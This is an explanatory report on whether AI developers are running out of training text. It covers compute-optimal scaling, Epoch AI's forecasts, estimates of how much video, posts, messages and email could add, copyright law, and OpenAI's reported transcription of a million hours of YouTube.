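# Video, licensed archives and private data as additions to the supply of AI training data

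## What it means to run out of training data

Training data is what an AI model learns from. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it has mostly been text that people wrote and put on the public web. Nicola Jones reported in Nature in December 2024 that the largest collections of training text grew about a hundredfold between 2020 and 2024, while the usable text on the web grew by less than 10% a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, therefore tried to forecast when a single training run would need all the public text worth using.

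Running out of training data would mean a shortage of additional text for models that need more than their predecessors did. Training doesn't use text up, so a developer can train next year's model on last year's web pages. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers identified three likely ways around the shortage: text generated by AI, learning from other kinds of data such as images and video, and methods that get more out of the same data. They doubted that developers would use private data, such as instant messages, on a large scale. Developers have also turned to video transcripts, books, licensed archives and data from their own users. How much those sources can help depends first on how much text a model needs.

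### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about 0.8 words, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words, or eight million books of 100,000 words each. Forecasters measure text in tokens rather than file size because the common ways of splitting text give similar totals, while file size depends heavily on compression.

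Most of the text goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates the procedure with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. Given the words "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token Jane Austen used, "people", and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more likely. Parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The software repeats this for every token in the collection. Because the next token is itself the right answer, nobody has to label the text, and almost any writing can serve as training data.

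Post-training comes later and uses much less data, which developers choose with more care. It can teach the model to follow instructions, to answer in ways that people prefer or to do a particular job, such as summarising documents. The boundary between the stages is not sharp. Apple, for example, began training its language models on bulk web text and then shifted in several stages to a mixture with better, longer and licensed documents. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that using "training" as a broad term can hide which data a developer used and for what purpose. The warning matters for small, expensive sources, because a licensed archive might improve a model late in its training and still add almost nothing to the total number of tokens.

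### Why larger training runs have called for more data

Until 2022, developers mostly used their growing computing budgets to train bigger models and kept the amount of training text about the same. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The best-known guidance of the time recommended that a developer with ten times the computation make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens.

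Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put that guidance to the test by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. One of their three methods fitted the results to a formula for the model's prediction error, L:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger model shrinks the middle term, and more text shrinks the last one. If D stays fixed, the last term does not change, however large the model becomes.

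Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained on D tokens needs C ≈ 6ND operations in total. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that as computation grows, it is best to increase N and D at about the same rate. Ten times the computation would then mean about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. They tested this prediction by training Chinchilla with the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly, against 60.0% for Gopher.

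Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became the usual rule of thumb for "compute-optimal" training, meaning training that gets the best result from a fixed amount of computation. If N is D/20, then C = 6D²/20, and solving for D gives the rule that Epoch AI's forecasters adopted in *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), a paper that they revised heavily in 2024:

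D = √((20/6)·C)

For a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, multiplying by 20/6 gives about 1.67 × 10²⁹, and the square root of that is about 4.1 × 10¹⁴. The run would therefore need roughly 400 trillion tokens to train a model of about 20 trillion parameters. Because of the square root, demand for data grows more slowly than computation, so a hundredfold increase in computation requires only ten times as much text.

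The number 20 is less certain than the formula suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a calibration from actual training runs that does not follow exactly from the fitted constants. Better text also lowers the ratio, according to research cited in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original result. The experiments behind the rule stopped at models of about 16 billion parameters, so applying it to one with 20 trillion means extrapolating to a model more than 1,000 times larger.

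Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. A small model costs less to run, so a company that expects many users may "overtrain" one, using far more text than it would under the rule. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter. Overtraining uses more text for the same amount of computation.

### The forecasts for public text

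Epoch AI's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, November 2022), projected the growth of training sets in two ways, from past growth and from the computation likely to be available. In both projections, the median date for exhausting high-quality text was 2024, and the paper's main conclusion was that developers would run out of it before 2026. Lower-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050. The paper called its assumption that trends would continue unrealistic, and gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040.

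For the 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index held about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they put the raw stock at about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that developers could train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. Because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once, they also multiplied the supply by up to five. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the revised paper, puts the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

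Demand was growing much faster than this supply. The datasets used to train notable language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. Four more years at that rate would bring the largest to about 330 trillion. The full forecast, which also allowed for limits on future computation, predicted that developers would be using the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. At that point a compute-optimal run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ operations and 400 trillion tokens, as in the example above. That is somewhat more tokens than the central estimate of the stock but well inside the interval.

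The date moved later mainly because subsequent research found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than hand-picked collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. Other experiments found that models could train on the same data several times with little loss, which multiplied the effective supply by another two to five.

Overtraining brings the date forward again. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would use up the stock by 2027 if they trained models on five times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and by 2025 at a hundred times. Developers overtrain to save money when serving customers, so the 2028 median is partly a forecast of business decisions.

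Progress would not stop when the training data ran out. Developers could keep training larger models on the same text. In a simple calculation from the error formula, this produced gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in computation before they levelled off. Better algorithms can also help models learn more from each token. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the forecasters, told Fortune (2024) that without more data, developers can't keep scaling up their models efficiently.

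The same growth rate makes it hard for any new source to postpone the date by much. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, adding a source as large as the entire effective stock of public text delays the date by less than ten months. Pablo Villalobos told Nature that even a tenfold increase in the stock would delay it by only around three years. A modest-sized source is therefore worth adding only if it is better than web text or if models can learn something from it that they can't learn from web text.

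### What the law treats as copying

Much of this material is under copyright, and the fact that it is publicly available doesn't mean its owner has agreed to its use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, developers copy works when they download them, and again when they convert, filter and combine them into datasets. They then copy the finished dataset to fast storage, and the training software makes temporary copies as it feeds the text to the model in batches. The model may also contain a copy if it has memorised a work closely enough to reproduce it, though how often that happens is disputed.

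In the United States each of these acts may infringe copyright unless the developer has permission or a defence. The main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and the developer has to prove that it applies. Courts weigh four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Copying for a new purpose favours the developer, while commercial use tends to count against it.
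2. The nature of the work. Copying factual writing is easier to defend than copying fiction or unpublished material.
3. The amount copied. Training usually takes whole works, which weighs against fair use unless the purpose justifies it.
4. The effect on the market for the work, including lost sales and lost licence fees.

The Office put particular weight on the fourth factor. It suggested that AI output could harm authors by flooding their market, even if no single output resembles a particular book. Lowenstein Sandler (2026), a law firm, notes that this idea is not in the statute and that controlling case law has not clearly adopted it. The Office's report was still a pre-publication version in mid-2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts. The courts' first rulings on AI training have been narrow.

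A developer can avoid the argument over fair use by buying permission, which may cover training, retrieval or both. A training licence lets the developer copy works into a dataset and use them to adjust the model's parameters. A retrieval licence lets an AI system look up a work when a user asks a question and add its text to the prompt for use in the answer, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Retrieval also involves copying, and the US Copyright Office considers that it needs its own fair use analysis. A newspaper can sell one permission and withhold the other, and a deal for retrieval alone adds nothing to the supply of training data.

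### Obtained, used and useful

Claims about a new source of data often confuse three quantities: how much data a developer downloaded, bought or collected, how much of that data the developer used in training, and the measured gain in ability that resulted.

Developers may collect far more data than they use for training. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, researchers got the best model by keeping only about 10% of a raw web collection. A company that announces a billion documents may therefore have trained on a small fraction of them. Token counts also do not directly measure a model's ability. To measure the gain from added data, researchers need to compare models that differ in little besides their data, ideally trained with the same amount of computation. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher came fairly close to that, but it tested the amount of text and the size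 of the model together and could not isolate the effect of any one data source.

The amount used in training is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because the leading laboratories disclose little about it. According to Nature, OpenAI did not give the size of the training set for o1, a model it released in 2024. Epoch AI's forecasters had to leave GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra out of their data for the same reason. They could only estimate about 13 trillion tokens for each model by applying the compute-optimal rule to an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That total is plausible if the developer followed the rule, but it doesn't show how many of the tokens came from books, transcripts or private messages. The U.S. Copyright Office often had to cite court filings and press reports on leaked documents for such details.

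## How much other sources were predicted to add

It is possible to estimate how many photographs, videos and messages exist without knowing which of them developers have used. Villalobos and colleagues did this in their 2024 revision and converted the total for each kind into text-token equivalents, the number of text tokens that would carry roughly the same information. All but one of the totals exceeded their estimate of 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, the part of the web that search engines cover.

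| Source | Published estimate (trillions of text-token equivalents) | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 300 | None |
| Video | 1,350 | About 4,050 at the stated 30 tokens a second |
| Posts on closed platforms | 760 | Reliable only to within a factor of ten |
| Instant messages | Over 1,000 | Over 1,600 at 7 tokens a message |
| Email | 625 | One year's mail; ten years would be about 6,250 |

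Even so, they concluded that images and video could not prevent a shortage. In August 2024 Epoch AI, the institute behind the earlier forecasts, published a longer study of how much AI training could grow by 2030. Its researchers were more hopeful about images and video, although they thought much less video existed.

### Counting photographs and video

Villalobos and colleagues started from an estimate that people take at least a trillion photographs a year, or ten trillion in a decade. To convert these into text, they used a low and a high figure from earlier research. One team had estimated that an image holds at least as much information as about three tokens of text, while the software that prepares images for AI models often turns each one into hundreds of tokens, many of them probably redundant. The geometric mean of 3 and 300 is 30, so ten trillion photographs come to 300 trillion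 tokens. That count includes photographs that people never share online, so a developer collecting images from the web would find fewer.

For video they began with YouTube, whose users upload more than 500 hours every minute. They assumed ten years of uploads at that rate and treated each second as worth one image, or 30 tokens. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the calculation is:

500 hours × 3,600 seconds × 525,600 minutes × 10 years × 30 tokens ≈ 280 trillion tokens

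The published figure for YouTube is 100 trillion tokens, which fits a rate of 10 tokens a second instead of 30. The error carries over into the total for all video, which the paper estimates by dividing YouTube's stock by 0.07 because YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic. At 10 tokens a second, the total is 1,350 trillion, the number in the paper. At 30, it is about 4,050 trillion, or eight times the text of the indexed web.

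Dividing by traffic is the weaker step, because traffic counts a film again each time someone streams it. Epoch AI's researchers instead started from an outside estimate of 14 billion YouTube videos averaging 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total, and judged that all the video on the internet came to about 10 trillion. The traffic method implies about 135 trillion. But Villalobos and colleagues themselves found it hard to argue that other sites held more varied and useful video than YouTube. If they were right, the useful total can't be much more than 20 trillion seconds, and Epoch's count is the better one.

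### Converting pictures and sound into tokens

Epoch AI counted an image or a second of video as 22 text tokens. It based this figure on an efficient image encoder, published in 2024, that could represent a small picture with 32 tokens chosen from a list of 2,048. Each of those tokens carries 11 bits of information, while a typical text token, chosen from about 65,000, carries 16, so the picture is equivalent to 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

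Other evidence implied very different token counts per image. One experiment suggested that a 32-by-32-pixel image added only two to four tokens' worth of information to a written description of it. In June 2024 OpenAI was charging for 255 tokens per medium-sized image, and the Chameleon model used 1,024. Epoch's researchers allowed for anything from 2 to 290 tokens and called the conversion an extremely rough guess. The estimate of 22 tokens may be too high for video, because successive frames are so alike. By Epoch's figures, a second of high-definition video takes up about a tenth of the storage of a good photograph.

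These rates measure how compactly software can record a picture, and a language model may learn much more or much less from the picture than the rate implies. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, so a transcript takes two or three tokens a second, while recording the sound itself, including voices, music and background noise, takes up to 100. Even if somebody talked through all 10 trillion seconds of video, the transcripts would come to about 30 trillion tokens, or 6% of the text on the indexed web.

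Epoch's researchers used the higher rate for audio and estimated the public stock at 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds, or 50 to 100 trillion tokens, after allowing for soundtracks that largely duplicate their videos. Podcasts account for much of it, with 143 million episodes averaging 40 minutes, or about 350 billion seconds. Transcripts of those podcasts would hold only about a trillion tokens. Private recordings probably exceed the public stock, since the researchers estimated that WhatsApp users alone had sent 1 trillion to 10 trillion seconds of voice notes in ten years.

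Unlike text, video is easy to produce in bulk. Manufacturers made about 7 billion image sensors in 2020, and Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce 1,000 times as much video as the web held, though most of it would show very little happening. They also expected astronomy and genomics to produce several million terabytes of data a year, equivalent at face value to about 10¹⁸ tokens, but with a lot of noise and repetition. Epoch AI later estimated that the world's genetic and protein databases probably hold only tens of trillions of tokens without the duplicates, since at most 0.4% of the human genome varies from person to person.

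### Posts, messages and email

A closed platform is a service, such as Facebook, with content that search engines mostly cannot reach. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who on average write one post of 60 tokens and five comments of 26 tokens each month. That makes about 7 trillion tokens a year. Villalobos and colleagues rounded this figure up to 10 trillion and multiplied it by ten years to get 100 trillion. They estimated 17 trillion tokens for Twitter and 8 trillion for Instagram, where captions are short.

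Together those three platforms hold only about 125 trillion tokens, so most of the researchers' total for all closed platforms is extrapolated. They again divided each platform's stock by its share of traffic. This gave 3,000 trillion tokens from Facebook's figures, 1,370 trillion from Twitter's and 580 trillion from Instagram's. Reddit, an open platform that they included as a check, gave only 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion, which they rounded to a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) when they added up the private stock.

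For instant messages, the researchers relied on a report that Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020. Messages in a sample of 6 million from WhatsApp averaged 5.66 words, which the researchers multiplied by 0.8 to get 4.5 tokens. A token is about 0.8 words, so they should have divided by 0.8, which gives about 7 tokens per message. The corrected flow is about 260 trillion tokens a year instead of 165 trillion, or about a quadrillion over four years.

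The email estimate covers only one year, but the paper compares it with the accumulated stock of other sources. People receive over 300 billion emails a day, or about 100 trillion a year. If 10% are unique and each contains 50 words, the unique emails add up to 625 trillion tokens. Ten years at the same rate, the period assumed for photographs and YouTube, would give more than 6,000 trillion. Email could therefore be the largest source of text on the list, if the guess that one message in ten is unique is roughly right.

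The researchers gave three reasons why this private text would be less useful than its size suggests. Training on it would gravely violate the privacy of people who never expected this use, and would probably face legal challenges. Social media posts are probably worse training material than web pages, and nobody had documented how chat messages compare. Competing companies also own different parts of the stock, so no developer is likely to train on all of it. Even Meta would have only about 108 trillion tokens from Facebook and Instagram posts, by the researchers' estimates.

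### How long a new source postpones the shortage

These totals far exceed the largest training sets of 2024, which held 10 to 18 trillion tokens. But demand for data was multiplying every year, and growth at that rate would quickly use up even a large new source.

Suppose that the largest training run uses D₀ tokens today and that the amount grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it is D₀gᵗ, and it equals the stock, S, when t = log(S/D₀)/log(g). If a new source makes the stock k times as large, the date moves to log(kS/D₀)/log(g). Subtracting one from the other leaves

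delay = log(k)/log(g)

If new sources multiply the stock of data by k, the extra time before it runs out doesn't depend on the size of today's datasets. It depends on the original stock only because that determines how large k is. If datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate that Villalobos and colleagues found in past datasets, tripling the stock delays the date it runs out by about a year and a quarter.

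| Stock multiplied by | Delay if use grows 2× a year | 2.4× a year | 2.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.4 years |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The researchers applied this reasoning to private data. They assumed a quadrillion tokens each for the indexed web, closed platforms and instant messages, which triples the stock, and wrote that the shortage would come about a year and a half later. That delay is slightly longer than the formula gives for growth of 2.4 times a year, and it matches growth of about 2.1 times. Their full forecast allowed for slower growth because it gave half its weight to a projection of the computation that developers could afford. The historical growth rate was also uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1.9 to 3.0 times a year, which would put the delay between one year and 1.8 years.

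One quadrillion tokens was a high estimate for the indexed web. With the median estimate of 510 trillion, adding the same private data would multiply the stock by almost five and delay its exhaustion by 1.8 years. Adding ten years of email to the original total of three quadrillion would make the stock about nine times that of the web alone, but would still delay exhaustion by only two and a half years.

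Video would extend the supply of training data by between five months and two and a half years, depending on which estimate of video tokens is used. Epoch's estimate of 10 trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens per second, adds 220 trillion tokens to the web's 510 trillion and extends the supply by five months. The published estimate of 1,350 trillion video tokens extends it by a year and a half, and the corrected estimate of 4,050 trillion by two and a half years.

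The formula leaves out growth in the stock. Epoch AI expected public text to grow by about 7% a year, which lengthens the delay from tripling the stock by about a month. The formula also treats every token as equally valuable. If a developer discards most of the new material as too poor to use, k is smaller than a raw token count would give.

### Why three times the data allows nine times the computation

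Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the data could support in 2030, and the effect of extra data looks much more encouraging by that measure. Under the 20-tokens-per-parameter rule, a run on D tokens takes 6D²/20 operations. Three times the data therefore supports nine times the computation, because the developer trains a model with three times as many parameters on three times as many tokens. Epoch's researchers thought that images, video and audio could plausibly triple the supply, and wrote that this would allow runs about ten times larger.

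A ninefold larger run and a delay of a year and a half are almost the same prediction, because computation for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year and at that rate would grow ninefold in 1.6 years. Part of the disagreement between the two publications therefore comes only from how they present a tripling of the data supply.

Epoch's central figures give less than a tripling, though. Ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video, at 22 tokens each, make 440 trillion tokens. Adding these to about 500 trillion tokens of text increases the supply by a factor of 1.9 and the possible computation by a factor of 3.5. A tripling of the supply would require each image and each second of video to be worth about 50 tokens, which is well inside the range of 2 to 290 but more than double the central guess.

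A smaller increase was enough to meet the demand Epoch projected. Its researchers expected electricity and chips to limit the largest training run of 2030 to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which would require roughly 820 trillion tokens. Text alone would not supply that many, but text with images and video would, even at 22 tokens each. Villalobos and colleagues had instead asked whether the new sources could keep up with demand that kept growing, which no fixed stock can do for long.

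After allowing for the uncertainties, Epoch put the effective supply in 2030 at between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens, an 80% interval. The highest number is 50 times the lowest, and squaring makes the gap far worse: the corresponding training runs range from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations. Epoch's illustration of the high end shows how this happens:

1. The indexed web holds 2,000 trillion tokens of text, four times the central estimate.
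2. There are 40 trillion images and seconds of video, worth 100 tokens each. They add 4,000 trillion, for a total of 6,000 trillion.
3. The stock doubles by 2030, to 12,000 trillion.
4. Developers discard 80% of it as poor quality, which leaves 2,400 trillion.
5. They train on the remainder ten times, for an effective supply of about 24,000 trillion, which Epoch rounds to 20,000 trillion.

None of these assumptions is unreasonable on its own, but they are multiplied together. Epoch's model also assumed that if the web held more text than expected, it would probably hold more images and video too, so errors in one estimate would rarely offset errors in another.

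Epoch's researchers could not tell from their model whether video would teach a language model much. They noted that some experiments had found benefits from combining speech with text, but that there was little research on whether training on one kind of data helps with another, and that images and video might do little for reasoning. At the time, images made up 10% to 40% of the training sets of multimodal models, which learn from images or sound as well as text. To expand the supply substantially, developers would have to use far more visual data than text. The researchers called data the most uncertain of the four constraints they had studied.

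### How fast developers have used data

Every delay in the table depends on how quickly training sets grow. If the largest training set grew 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, it would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, put recent growth for leading language models at 2.7 times a year.

Disclosures from 2025 fit that range. Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, in 2024. A year later, it released Llama 4 Scout, trained on about 40 trillion (2.7 times as many), and Alibaba released Qwen3, trained on about 36 trillion (2.4 times as many). Meta's total includes images and video, and Alibaba's includes text generated by its earlier models. Some developers built leading models with less data. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion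 tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.

The evidence for 2026 is more indirect because the leading American laboratories keep their dataset sizes secret. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that tracks the resources behind AI, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their largest training runs grew equally fast, the compute-optimal rule would require 1.7 to 2 times as much data each year. But spending is only a loose guide to training because much of it goes to serving customers. At 1.7 times a year, tripling the stock of data would cover about two more years of growth.

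According to the 2025 forecast, the use of human text could grow more slowly because developers were putting more computation into reasoning training, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems for its R1 model, which generated trillions of tokens from them. If most additional computation goes into this training, developers could keep expanding their runs while using up the web's text much more slowly.

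Epoch's researchers had raised their estimate of how much data images and video could add. They wrote that multimodal data might multiply the public stock by ten or more, enough for training sets to keep growing at past rates until 2030. With the 2024 counts of images and video, a tenfold increase would require about 225 tokens per image or second of video, close to the top of the earlier range. The researchers expected developers to use much more visual data in the near term, because models still answered simpler questions about pictures less well than people did. They were unsure whether developers would want so much of it in the longer term, since that would depend on whether the extra data made models correspondingly more capable.

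### Claims that the data had already run out

Executives and prominent researchers made bolder statements and supported them with fewer calculations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was among the more cautious. In a 2023 interview that Villalobos and colleagues cite, he gave a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt AI scaling.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", as Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters. In CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he argues that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He compared data to fossil fuel and said the field had reached "peak data". Epoch's forecasts rely on the same contrast between fast-growing computing power and a nearly fixed stock of data. But a nearly fixed stock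 may still be largely unused, and his argument doesn't show how much was left.

The next month, Elon Musk went further, saying in an interview covered by Fortune (2025) that AI training had exhausted "the cumulative sum of human knowledge". Nairametrics (2025) quotes him as saying that this happened in 2024 and included "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos". His claim is inconsistent with the known figures. The largest dataset that a developer had disclosed by then, Alibaba's for its Qwen2.5 models, held about 18 trillion tokens, or less than 4% of the estimated text on the indexed web. Even if only a tenth of that text was worth using, the dataset was equal to little more than a third of the usable part. Video was even further from being exhausted, since YouTube's share alone would come to about 190 trillion tokens at Epoch's rate.

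Neema Raphael, the chief data officer of Goldman Sachs, also said "We've already run out of data" in an episode of the bank's *AI Exchanges* (2025) recorded that September. As evidence, he cited a popular hypothesis that DeepSeek had trained its models cheaply on the output of other models. If true, this would show that copying a model costs less than building one from scratch, but a developer might copy a model however much human text was still available.

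Raphael didn't expect the shortage to hold AI back much, partly because companies had a lot of "trapped enterprise data" that nobody had used yet. His colleague George Lee also pointed to the world's video and to data that robots could generate in virtual environments. Neither man estimated how much company data exists, and Raphael's examples were of Goldman's records helping its own traders and salespeople. A bank that uses its records this way may get a better tool without adding to the supply of training data for general-purpose models.

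According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, Sutskever later argued that AI had left an "age of scaling" for an "age of research", because more computation and data no longer guaranteed progress. He wanted to find out why people learn far more efficiently than models do. Epoch AI still maintained in November 2026 that training with more computation, power and data had consistently improved performance. If Sutskever is right, even a tenfold larger stock of data could bring disappointing gains, and counting tokens would not show this.

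## Transcribed speech: OpenAI's million hours of YouTube

OpenAI turned to recorded speech a year before Epoch AI published its first forecast of a shortage. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (Metz, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that the company had used up its supply of reputable English text by late 2021. Its researchers had already collected computer code from GitHub, databases of chess moves, and descriptions of school tests and homework from the study site Quizlet. They needed much more for GPT-4 and discussed transcribing podcasts, audiobooks and YouTube videos, generating text with AI, and buying start-ups that had collected a lot of data.

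OpenAI built a speech recogniser called Whisper, and a team used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, personally helped collect the videos. The transcripts then went into the training data for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. This account comes from people who spoke to the newspaper anonymously. Eight described the shortage, six explained the purpose of Whisper, and two described Brockman's part in the work. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the account, and said only that it used "numerous sources" of data.

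OpenAI must have run out of the kinds of text it trusted in 2021, rather than web pages in general. It probably trained even GPT-4 on only about 13 trillion tokens, a small fraction of the text on the indexed web.

### How a recording becomes training text

A developer downloads the sound and cuts it into short pieces, which for Whisper are 30 seconds long. Software turns each piece into a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each pitch is at each moment. The recogniser then predicts the words from the chart, one token at a time. It works much like a language model, except that it predicts each token from the sound as well as the preceding words. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings that already had transcripts on the web.

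Raw transcripts need cleaning. Music, silence and background noise produce little usable text, and a recogniser sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. People also repost the same clips, so a developer who doesn't remove duplicates will train on some speeches many times. It also makes sense to compare the transcripts with written sources, because a scripted lecture, a song or an audiobook may already be in the dataset as text, and the transcript would only add a worse copy.

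Some errors survive all this. Recognisers mishear names and technical terms, and a plain transcript doesn't show who is speaking, so an interview can read as if one person said everything. Whisper also occasionally invents text. Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and her colleagues reported in 2024 that roughly 1% of its transcripts of short recordings contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Web text is full of mistakes too, so this error rate probably wouldn't ruin a training set. But invented sentences are usually fluent, so a filter for garbled text will let them through.

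### How little text an hour of speech contains

At 130 words a minute, an hour of speech contains 7,800 words, or 9,750 tokens. A million hours therefore contain just under 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the estimated training data for GPT-4. The newspaper reported "more than" a million hours, but even five million would have supplied less than 0.4%. Developers often train several times on text they value, and OpenAI could have done this with the transcripts, but four passes over 10 billion tokens would still make up only 0.3% of the total.

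| Text | Tokens | Compared with the raw text of the indexed web |
|---|---|---|
| A million hours of speech | 10 billion | 0.002% |
| Estimated training data of GPT-4 | 13 trillion | 2.5% |
| All online video, if somebody talked throughout | 21 to 33 trillion | 4% to 6.5% |
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 100% |

A million hours is also a tiny part of YouTube, whose users upload that much in less than a day and a half, so OpenAI could have transcribed far more. The third row of the table shows the most text that transcription could yield if all 10 trillion seconds of online video were speech. Much of that video is music, games or scenery, so the real total must be well below that.

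Even half of that total is about as much text as GPT-4 is thought to have used, so it would have seemed enormous to a developer planning a model in 2021. It is much smaller relative to later demand. If datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, adding the full 21 to 33 trillion tokens to the text of the web would delay the point at which developers run out by two and a half to four weeks.

Researchers have published their own transcript collections, which are also small. In 2020 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, included the subtitles of 173,536 YouTube videos, about a billion tokens, in the Pile, an open training collection. Proof News reported in 2024 that Anthropic, Apple, Nvidia and Salesforce had all used these subtitles to train models. YouTube-Commons, from the French company Pleias, is much larger, with about 45 billion words from openly licensed videos, but that total includes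 machine translations of the same transcripts. The Common Pile, which a group led by EleutherAI released in 2025, includes Whisper transcripts of more than 470,000 hours of openly licensed YouTube videos. At 9,750 tokens an hour, that would be about 4.6 billion tokens, nearly half of what OpenAI is said to have gathered.

### Whether speech teaches something that writing doesn't

Since transcripts add so little to the total, their value depends on how they differ from written text. Metz describes the attraction for OpenAI as "conversational text", which a company about to build a chatbot had obvious reasons to want. People also explain things aloud that they seldom write down, such as how to fix a particular tap, and some languages have far more speakers than writers. But a transcript of a repair video loses whatever the speaker was pointing at, so a reader can't tell which part "Now turn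 this one until it clicks" refers to.

OpenAI has not published a comparison of GPT-4 with and without the transcripts, so nobody outside the company can tell what they contributed. The nearest public evidence comes from DoReMi, a method for deciding how much of each kind of text to use, which researchers at Google and Stanford published in 2023. They first trained a small, 280-million-parameter model on the Pile in its usual proportions. They then trained a second small model, repeatedly increasing the share of the kinds of text where its predictions were worst relative to the first model's. Finally, they used the resulting mixture to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

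The method raised the share of YouTube subtitles from 0.4% to 5%, one of the largest increases for any source. The big model's average accuracy on a set of test tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of the same model trained on the usual mixture. The experiment doesn't show how much the YouTube subtitles contributed to this gain, because it changed the shares of all 22 sources at once, and ordinary web text went from 11% to 61%. The result suggests that having more YouTube subtitles was useful, but it doesn't show that speech was the reason. The method may have favoured them because they were in many languages, and it reduced the share of film and television subtitles, which are full of conversation, from 1.2% to 0.5%.

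The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had discussed training GPT-5 on transcripts of public YouTube videos. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did. Transcripts are unlikely to have been a main part of the training data. To fill a tenth of a dataset of 40 trillion tokens, the size of the one Meta used for Llama 4 Scout, a developer would need about 410 million hours of continuous talk, or roughly a sixth of everything on YouTube. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have expected more from text generated by AI. He told a conference in May 2023 that the usable data on the internet "will run out" and that companies would eventually train on such text.

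### YouTube's rules and Google's own transcripts

YouTube's terms forbid using its videos for applications that are "independent" of the site and accessing them by "any automated means (such as robots, botnets or scrapers)". Metz reports that some OpenAI employees discussed whether transcription might break these rules. They knew that they were in a legal grey area but believed that training on the videos was fair use. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, however, and does not address whether OpenAI broke the terms of service, which are a contract between YouTube and its users.

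Five people with knowledge of Google's practices told the newspaper that Google, which owns YouTube, had also transcribed YouTube videos to train its models. Two people said that some Google employees knew what OpenAI was doing and did not try to stop it, because a public complaint might have drawn attention to Google's own use. A Google spokesman, Matt Bryant, said that the company had no knowledge of OpenAI's practices, prohibited unauthorised scraping or downloading, and took action when it had a clear legal or technical basis. Both accounts could be true if the employees who knew never told anyone with the authority to act.

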